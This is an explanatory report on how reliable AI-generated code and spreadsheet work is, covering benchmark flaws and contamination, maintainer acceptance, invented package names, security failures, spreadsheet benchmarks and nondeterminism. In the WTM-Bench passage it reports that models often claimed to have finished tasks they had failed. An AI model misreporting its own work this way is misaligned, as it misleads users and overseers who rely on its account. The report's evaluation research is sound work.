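In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked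 for features that the issue didn't request. One such issue describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on the answers. The issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks, and all three could reproduce fixes or task descriptions in exact detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number.

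The flaws and the leaks together make recent scores hard to believe as measures of skill. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If nobody could pass them, no score could exceed 83.6%. But in June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%, or about 22 failures in 500, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82. Perhaps the auditors were too harsh, or the model is good at guessing what hidden tests require. It probably also passed some of these tasks from memory.

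OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, a data company, had built it with longer tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a new audit found about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Reviews by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers, five to a task, identified 249. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

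Many of the flaws were again tests that reject correct code. The audit also found tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass, which is more worrying for a user. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If 30% of tasks are broken, at least 10 points of an 80.3% score must come from broken tasks.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro. In June its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on the benchmark, against about 80% for Anthropic's newest models. Datacurve's own audit reached a similar verdict to OpenAI's, finding that the benchmark's graders were wrong on roughly a third of the attempts it reviewed. But Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 led that one by sixteen points. Although both companies had an interest in the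 result, their agreement is still some evidence against SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI's audit at least had five outside checks on each disputed task.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

A code change must do more than pass tests to be accepted into a software project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the other requirements in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

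The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although the projects had accepted all of them years before. METR used this figure to adjust the models' results for the maintainers' strictness. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, would score 34/68, or 50% of the human baseline. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it.

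Some patches were rejected over style or the project's conventions. Others were rejected as incorrect because they did not resolve the issue or broke something else, and these are silent failures in the benchmark's terms.

The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. The models also got one try and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR limited the analysis to models that had been the best of their time.

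METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair rejections are much more common. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, but they measured different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a model kept failing and checked whether the tests were fair. A maintainer might reject a patch for clumsy code even if the test it failed was unfair.

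Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks, each of which took a project maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. The grader uses ordinary tests to check the code's behaviour. It also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault, and checks that the patch changes only the files it should. One language model judges readability against written criteria. Another adapts the tests when a correct solution uses different names, which would have prevented the failures over `get_annotation`.

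The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and a patch that passes every blocker scores the weighted share of criteria it satisfies. The benchmark's score is therefore lower than the share of acceptable patches. If 60% of patches pass every blocker and those patches average 80%, the benchmark's score is 48%.

Blockers can also fail code that works. In one task, the model has to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text, but the patch gets zero because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. That matters to a maintainer, but not to someone who just needs a working script that afternoon. A low FrontierCode score therefore doesn't show how often the code gives wrong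 answers.

Cognition also advertises FrontierCode as more accurate than its rivals, but its post contains two versions of the claim. One is that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives (bad patches that pass) than SWE-bench Pro. The other is that it has 81% fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks". Only the first would show how much less often bad patches pass.

### Scores in late 2026

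Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than before, and more of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning whether the agent does what the request implies but doesn't state. If a request mentions a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In the invoice example, the agent should correct the threshold in all twelve monthly sheets after a complaint about January's.

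The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 49.1% (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Other benchmarks give very different impressions of the same generation of models. FrontierSWE has 34 very long tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. Models get up to 20 hours for each task, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. Real-SWE uses private code licensed from companies, which models are unlikely to have seen in training (Specific Labs, *Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026).

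| Benchmark | Tasks | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 bug fixes in public Python projects | 95.5% (Mythos 5, June) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 longer tasks | 80.3% (Mythos 5, June) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 newly written tasks | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 tasks of up to 20 hours | 69.9% (Fable 5.2, November) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes that a maintainer would accept | 49.1% (Fable 5.2, November) |
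| Real-SWE | 10 tasks in private company code | 38.8% (Fable 5.1, September) |

The rows come from different months and models, so the table can't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The last benchmark also has only ten tasks. Each of the eight set-ups made 80 attempts in total, so 38.8% is 31 successes, and one unusual task could move the score by ten points.

A cleaner comparison keeps the models fixed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives September scores for several models on the same four benchmarks, two of which are versions of Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line:

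| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, ranks first on the old Terminal-Bench but is about 30 points behind on the new one. When Cognition updated FrontierCode, SWE-2 similarly fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while GPT-6 Astra fell only from 53.3% to 42.8%. Cognition deserves credit for publishing this result. Models that look equal on an easy benchmark may be far apart on harder work, and a buyer who saw only the first three rows would have missed the difference.

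Even scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable, because the tasks and effort settings can differ. FrontierCode's first version had three overlapping sets of tasks, and Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 13.4% for Opus 4.8 without naming the task set, but the Opus score means it is almost certainly the hardest 50. In Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 41.1%. Higher effort doesn't always raise scores, however. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting down.

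### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use code from packages, which programmers download by name from public registries. Models sometimes invent plausible package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the names of the packages the code needed against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In total, the models invented more than 205,000 different names.

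When generated code calls for a package that doesn't exist, the installation normally fails and the user sees an error message. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who guesses which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, and the installation will then work. Spracklen and colleagues tested how predictable these names are by taking 500 prompts that had produced invented names and repeating each one ten times. Of the invented names, 43% came back every time, so an attacker could collect them by asking the same questions.

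The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates should not be taken as current. An agent that runs its own code would also notice a failed installation and could try something else. This removes only the harmless cases, because a malicious package registered by an attacker installs normally. The lookup also misses these packages, because it counts a name as real if anyone had registered it by the time the researchers made their lists.

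### Code that works and is not safe

Functional tests check that a program works when someone uses it properly, so they can miss security flaws that appear only when someone misuses it. Suppose a firm puts its invoices online, and customers fetch theirs by number. A program that returns whichever invoice a customer asks for will pass every test in which customers request their own, even though it also gives them access to other customers' invoices.

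*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generated code both works and is secure. In each of its 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks, a model had to write the server side of a web application. The researchers ran functional tests on each program and then attacked it. OpenAI's o1 did best on functional correctness, with 62% of its programs correct. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. If that average held for o1, about 31% of its programs would have both worked and withstood the attacks.

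Those attacks give a minimum rate of flawed programs, because a successful attack proves a flaw, but a program that survives may have a weakness that nobody tried to exploit. The rate is nearly two years old and comes from models that developers have since replaced several times, but a benchmark with only functional tests would still give full marks to the leaky invoice server.

### What happens after the merge

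Benchmarks measure code that nobody goes on to use, but a company can track what happens to generated code in its own products. One common measure is the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the revert rate did not rise.

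This is useful evidence against the fear that writing code faster would bring a wave of changes bad enough to revert. It covers real work by many people, with no hidden tests to memorise. But if the share of changes reverted stays constant while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. Developers told to double their output may also have split their work into smaller pull requests, each with less that could go wrong.

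A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. Roughly:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone notices × share of noticed faults that lead to a revert

In a hypothetical example, if 10% of changes have a fault, and people notice half of those and revert 40% of the ones they notice, the revert rate is 2%. If faults then double to 20% but busier reviewers and users notice only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2%. Many teams also repair a fault with a further change instead of a revert, and the revert rate doesn't count those repairs. A change that used `>=` for the invoices would count as a success until a customer complained about being chased for payment on day 30, and probably afterwards too, since the obvious repair is to delete one character rather than revert the change.

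## How often are generated formulas and spreadsheet answers right?

Unlike most software projects, spreadsheets rarely come with tests, so researchers need another way to grade generated formulas. With exact match, the grader accepts a formula only if its text is identical to a reference formula. A grader can also run both formulas on the given sheet and compare the results, or repeat the comparison on copies of the sheet with altered data. For longer answers, an expert can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and pass an answer only if it meets all of them.

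### Four verdicts on the same invoices

Suppose the grader's sheet has four invoices and omits the one that is exactly 30 days late. The reference formula, `=SUMIFS(B2:B5,C2:C5,">30",D2:D5,"<>Yes")`, returns 600. In the altered copy, the invoice of 100 becomes 150 and the invoice of 300 is 30 days late instead of 10, so the right total is 650. The rubric requires the right total, a formula that still works when the data change, and a note that one invoice has a blank in the "disputed" column.

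| Reply | Exact match | Result on given sheet | Result on altered sheet | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference formula, with no note | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| `=SUMPRODUCT((C2:C5>30)*(D2:D5<>"Yes")*B2:B5)`, with a note about the blank | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The reference formula with `>=30` | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The number 600, typed into the cell | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

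Exact-match scoring rejects the second reply, which is the most useful of the four. Scoring by the result on the given sheet accepts all four, including a typed number that will be wrong as soon as somebody edits an invoice.

The choice of grading method can nearly double a model's score. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) graded the same models in two ways on a collection of about 70,000 requests and formulas. Formulas from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the text of the reference formula in 34.0% of cases and its result in 66.1%. Exact match would have counted nearly half of the formulas with the right result as wrong. The gap was smaller for Xie's own model (74.9% and 87.1%), which had trained on formulas from this collection and learned their style. The `>=30` formula is a counterexample to Xie's argument that running a formula on a single table validates it completely.

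*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether generated formulas still work when the data in a sheet changes. It uses 912 questions from Excel forums. Annotators changed the data in each sheet twice, paying attention to awkward cases such as an empty cell that should contain a zero. A reply had to be right on every version, and the best score at the time was 23.65%. The expected answers for the altered sheets came from reapplying the forum users' solutions, so any mistake in those solutions would carry over, as with HumanEval's reference solutions.

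### The first tests of ChatGPT

Thorne (2023), in *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation*, gave GPT-4 a problem that researchers had long used to study human errors. The task is to price a garden wall that is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Granite costs £5 per cubic foot. Two people work three eight-hour days at £5 an hour plus a 20% bonus, and the bid adds a 30% profit margin. The materials cost 240 × 5 = £1,200 and the wages 2 × 3 × 8 × 5 × 1.2 = £288, so the bid is:

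(1,200 + 288) × 1.3 = £1,934.40

ChatGPT multiplied the materials by the number of workers, the days, the bonus and the margin, but left out the hours and the hourly wage. Its formula gives £11,232. Thorne then explained how to calculate the wages, and ChatGPT got them right in a separate formula. But when Thorne asked for the whole bid in one formula, ChatGPT multiplied the materials by the hours and the hourly wage as well, which gives £449,280. The formula needed a plus sign between the materials and the wages. Thorne blames missing brackets, but brackets make no difference in a chain of multiplications.

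When Thorne repeated the task in 2025, 16 of the 20 models listed in the results got it right. Two of the others produced a bid of £2,683.20, which charges the wages three times, and a third produced one of £2,308.80, which charges them twice. These smaller errors are more dangerous than a bid of £449,280 for a garden wall, because a builder is more likely to send them out.

In *ChatGPT and Excel*, O'Beirne (2023) tested ChatGPT on lookup formulas, which find a value in a table. In one exercise the table listed several price changes for each product, and the formula had to return the price on a given date. After several rewordings, ChatGPT produced a long formula that returned the right price for a lobster appetiser, 16.24, but the wrong price for Granny Smith apples, where the correct answer was 14.98. The formula lacked the setting for an exact match, so Excel used a search method that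 works only on sorted lists. For the appetiser, this happened to find the right row, a result O'Beirne labelled "Correct, lucky". Another formula was right in its first cell but failed further down the column, because its search range moved down with each copy.

Both studies used a handful of prompts, so they can show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often.

### Small questions and whole workbooks

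By early 2026, the leading models could answer most simple questions about a spreadsheet. For *FinSheet-Bench*, Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026) built 24 files that copy the layout of real private-equity reports but contain invented companies and figures. They pasted each file into the prompt as plain text and asked one question at a time, about 500 per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, answering 82.4% correctly.

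Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. These are the combined results of the three best models:

| Task | Right |
|---|---|
| Look up a single fact | 93.6% |
| List the companies in the newest fund | 93.3% |
| Sort the companies by earnings | 79.2% |
| Calculate totals, averages or maximums | 76.2% |
| Count the companies or investments in each fund | 66.7% |
| Find the median debt ratio for every fund | 33.3% |

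Counting was harder than it sounds because the models had to work out where one fund ended and the next began, and the conversion to text had removed the colours and borders that help a human reader do this. The models also had no tools, so they had to find each median without running a formula.

Most models did worse on larger files. The average across all ten set-ups was 48.6% on the largest file, which has 152 companies in eight funds. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both fell to 55% on that file even with extended reasoning, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82%. Layout also mattered. Two versions of another file each had about 59 companies, yet the average was 86.2% on one and 55.2% on the other. Ravnik and colleagues think models scored lower on the second version because of changes such as the removal of the column that names each company's fund.

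Building or repairing a whole workbook is much harder than answering a question about one. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 business tasks written by finance professionals, with an average of 11.8 sheets and about 594 cells to change per task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 34.89%. The 24 charting tasks are graded with rubrics. In the other tasks, a workbook passes only if every cell matches the experts' version, including cells the model should have left alone.

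The benchmark also records the share of required changes that the model got right. In the financial modelling tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in 89.69% of the required cells correctly but completed only 34% of the tasks without a mistake. The workbooks that failed must therefore have had about 84% of these cells right on average:

(89.69 − 34) / (100 − 34) = 84.4%

A workbook like that would save an expert a lot of typing, but someone would still have to find the wrong cells. In one failed task, the model used a standard definition, dividing total equity by the number of shares, but its formulas referred to the wrong rows. Only 4.1% of the cells in that task were right.

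Models did worst at debugging. The experts planted ten types of error, including double counting, reversed signs, mixed units, averages over the wrong range and numbers typed into formulas. The instructions did not identify the errors or their locations. Claude Opus 4.6 fully repaired 12% of these workbooks. It corrected 86.6% of the cells affected by reversed signs but only 18.4% of those affected by formulas that display an error message such as `#REF!`. Error messages are the easiest errors for a user to notice, but their cause may be several sheets away. The size of the workbook probably matters too. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 errors that Thorne had planted in a small profit-and-loss sheet, although it did not have to fix them.

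People more often use these models through products built into a spreadsheet program. The researchers had human operators try four such products on 30 tasks, and Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%. None of the products beat the models in the researchers' own set-up. With only 30 tasks, the margin of error on 15.4% is about 13 percentage points either way, so the results are weak evidence of which product is best.

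### Requests that leave things out

The *SpreadsheetBench 2* instructions average 429 words, far more than most people would type. To test how much that detail matters, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Future*, removed formulas, charts, pivot tables (interactive summaries) and formatting rules from real finished workbooks and asked models to restore them. Their benchmark, WTM-Bench, has 150 tasks, each with three versions of the request. In one example, the most detailed version gives the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells to fill and the chart's axes. The shortest is "Create a scatter chart in Sheet1 using Age and BMI data." The sheet has no BMI column, so the model must infer that it needs to create one.

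Scores fell as the requests became shorter. On the shortest version, the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 with VBA (Excel's built-in programming language), restored the original exactly in 33.7% of tasks. The same model scored 18.7% with a common Python package for editing spreadsheets, so the software a model uses can matter as much as the model.

Part of the fall may come from the grading. Several different workbooks could satisfy a short request, but the grader compares each reply with the original author's workbook. Of 1,858 failed attempts at the shortest requests, 62.3% lacked the requested object and 26.2% had it in the wrong place, which a user who never specified a location might not mind. Another 11.6% had the right object in the right place but with wrong values, which is the hardest failure to notice. The models' own reports were little help in detecting failures. In the worst failures,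 Claude models reported finishing the job as much as 80.7% of the time, and GPT models 43.2%.

Surge AI, a company that produces training and test data for AI models, built a benchmark from the kind of short request colleagues often send each other when both know the file. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes the benchmark's 70 requests, which were written by professionals in 13 fields and each come with a complete workbook or data file. Of the 70, 58 never use the word "tab" or "sheet", so the model has to work out where to look. It has up to an hour and can run its own code. The professionals also wrote 791 criteria, about 11 per request, and an AI judge that can open the file checks the answer against them. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its request.

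Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations (models with particular reasoning settings) five times on each request. When they released the benchmark on September 30, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. The median configuration scored 19.3%.

In one failed attempt, the model Muse Spark 1.3 was asked to make a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks" from a workbook of rents. A break is a clause that lets a party end a lease early, and it is actionable if there is still time to give notice. The model found all six tenancies with a discount about to end and gave their correct rental values. It left out three tenancies that belonged in the table only because the tenant could leave early. These were on a separate tab called BreakClauses, where a filter hid one of them.

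Researchers describe such an answer with two measures. Precision is the share of listed items that belong in the answer, and recall is the share of items belonging in the answer that the model listed:

precision = 6/6 = 100%
recall = 6/9 = 67%

A property manager who checked every line of the table would find nothing wrong, because the error is that some tenancies are missing. The only way to find them is to go back through the workbook, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. GPT 6 Astra made the same kind of mistake with a clinical data dictionary, listing only three of the eight codes for housebound patients, all with correct values.

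### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | What counts as right | Best score | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSheet-Bench | An answer close enough to the right one | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Every cell matches, or share of criteria met for charts | 34.9% | 23.7% |
| WTM-Bench, shortest requests | The restored objects match the original | 33.7% | Not tested |
| GDP.xlsx | The answer meets every criterion | 38.3% | About 10% |

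Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from about 10% to 82.4% on three of these tests, so most of the variation comes from the tests. The tasks range in size from looking up one company to changing hundreds of cells.

The grading is also far stricter in some tests than in others. FinSheet-Bench can accept a number within 5% of the right one, so 620 would pass as the invoice total instead of 600. It can also accept a list that overlaps 75% with the correct list. A rent table with eight of the nine tenancies could pass under that rule, but it would fail in GDP.xlsx. All-or-nothing grading also lowers scores quickly as criteria accumulate. If a model met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 11 only 40% of the time:

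0.92¹¹ ≈ 0.40

The strictness is reasonable when an incomplete answer is useless or harmful, as the rent table might be, but it is harder to justify for a draft that an expert will revise anyway.

Task selection also lowers the scores. Each GDP.xlsx task started from a piece of work on which leading models had failed. Such a benchmark is good for measuring progress, but its scores would be low even if models handled most office requests well. Uniyal and colleagues also made their benchmark harder than everyday work by balancing the types of task. Pivot table tasks made up 0.8% of their full collection but 15.3% of the benchmark, and no model scored above 10% on them, even with partial credit.

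Accuracy should be close to the 93.6% for simple lookups when a user asks for one fact from a tidy table, but work on a workbook with a dozen linked sheets can be expected to contain at least one mistake more often than not. The 2026 results, except those from GDP.xlsx, come from models released by early that year, and newer models may do better. On GDP.xlsx, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

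### How often do people get spreadsheets wrong?

People make mistakes in spreadsheets too. Raymond Panko, an information-systems researcher, reviewed the evidence in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998) and found that people typically get a few per cent of cells wrong. This fits the range of one to five per cent of formula cells that Thorne and Collins cite. It sounds low, but a large sheet gives many chances to go wrong. If each of *n* formulas has a probability *p* of containing an error, independently of the others, then:

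P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a workbook with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing at least one error at an error rate of 1% per formula, and a more than 99% chance at 5%. Most large workbooks made by people would also fail the all-or-nothing standard of *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

The garden wall problem allows a rough comparison between students and models. When Panko and Sprague gave it to students in the 1990s, about a third got it wrong, compared with four of the 20 models in 2025. However, some of the models may have had the advantage of learning from published research, where the problem had appeared for decades. Thorne's 2023 paper included the full prompt.

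The human error rate of one to five per cent and the roughly 10% of cells that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong in financial modelling are based on different ways of counting errors. Studies of human error usually count the cell where a mistake began, whereas the benchmark counts every required cell with a wrong value, so one bad formula can add hundreds of dependent cells to the total.

The benchmarks can't show how models compare with professionals either, because their builders chose tasks that people could solve. Before a task could enter *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two finance professionals who had not written it had to solve it independently, and the builders dropped about 80 of roughly 400 candidates. A fair comparison would give professionals and models the same unfiltered tasks, the same time limit and the same grader.

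The best-known human spreadsheet error also shows how little a correct formula can guarantee. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth averaged −0.1% a year in advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP. The rows missing from their calculation, which Thorne blames for the false conclusion, were only part of the problem. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2014), Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average as 2.2% and criticised three things:

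- A formula left out five countries: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The analysis excluded some available data from the years after the Second World War, when certain countries had both high debt and fast growth.
- The average gave every country equal weight, however long its debt had stayed above 90%. A single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point difference in the average. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but defended their weighting. A model that wrote the averaging formula with the full range would have fixed this error but left the other two problems, and a grader who used Reinhart and Rogoff's method as the reference would have marked the result correct.

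## Does the same request give the same answer twice?

A pass@1 of 50% does not show whether a model solves the same tasks on every attempt. If its results vary from one attempt to the next, a firm that gets a correct invoice formula in January may get a wrong one from the same request in February.

### Why the answers vary

Much of the variation comes from the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model writing the invoice formula gives `>` a probability of 0.8 and `>=` a probability of 0.2. At temperature 1, one formula in five has the wrong symbol. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the right symbol rises to:

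0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

A low temperature makes outputs more alike but not more correct. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in this example is the right symbol. If the model had given `>=` the higher probability, the symbol would be wrong every time.

A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, which should in theory produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

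Horace He shows that the same request can get different answers mainly because the number of requests the server handles together varies. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. This changes the results only slightly, but it can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and all the later text builds on that token. A common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Horace He shows that this is not the main cause, since the same multiplication on the same data gives identical results however often it runs.

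Thinking Machines asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the server always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were the same. This slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so most users of commercial models cannot.

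Two answers can differ in their text and both be right, as the SUMIFS and SUMPRODUCT formulas for the invoices are. Consistency depends on whether the results are equally good, so measuring it requires judging every attempt.

### Any of k attempts, or all of them

Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them are correct. Someone then picks *k* of the *n* attempts at random. The chance that at least one of the *k* is correct is pass@k, and the chance that all of them are correct is pass^k:

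pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If five of six attempts are correct, pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts from the six. All 15 include at least one correct attempt, so pass@4 is 1. Only five contain only correct attempts, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

A high pass@k helps a developer whose tests can pick out the correct attempt, but pass^k is the relevant figure for a user who cannot check the output. If the firm asks for a new invoice formula every month and each has a 5/6 chance of being right, the chance of a full year without a mistake is (5/6)¹², or 11%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often all *k* attempts succeed, because average accuracy measures only what a system can do.

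The formulas are easy to misuse. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats each test of a single program as a separate attempt. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed, but this method gives it a pass@5 of 0.976. The paper calls the corrected figure "reliability@k", but that name is also misleading, because the figure is still the chance that at least one attempt works.

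*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, uses another measure, outcome consistency. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. For each task, (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), to its maximum of 0.25, which occurs when *p* is one half.

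| Correct attempts out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that is always wrong gets an outcome consistency score of 1, the same as a model that is always right, so the score means little without an accuracy score. An agent based on GPT-4.1 failed consistently in *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark that asks coding agents to improve code without changing what it does. Its overall improvement score was exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

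### Repeated attempts at coding tasks

According to *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), Ouyang and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of repeated coding requests and found that the correctness of ChatGPT's code varied when the same request was repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured such variation on a much larger scale in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times with every combination of three open models, two temperature settings (one of them 0) and two scaffolds (the software that lets a model read files and run commands), for a total of 60,000 runs.

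The best and worst of ten scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. A model that beats its predecessor by two or three points in a single run may therefore be no better. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, and it could lower scores. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0.

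With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times, so the result depended on the attempt for 37.4% of tasks. Its successes were concentrated on certain tasks. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. Devstral-2, a stronger model, was more consistent, solving 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and 49.1% all five times.

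Some researchers report the best of several runs. *Lita* (2025), a paper on a simple coding agent, acknowledges that results vary even at temperature 0 but reports the highest of four scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of four will be about 1.5 points above the average.

The models in the 60,000 runs were much weaker than the best available, but other coding agents show a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores are two to three times higher when agents need to solve a task at least once in three attempts than when they need to solve it all three times.

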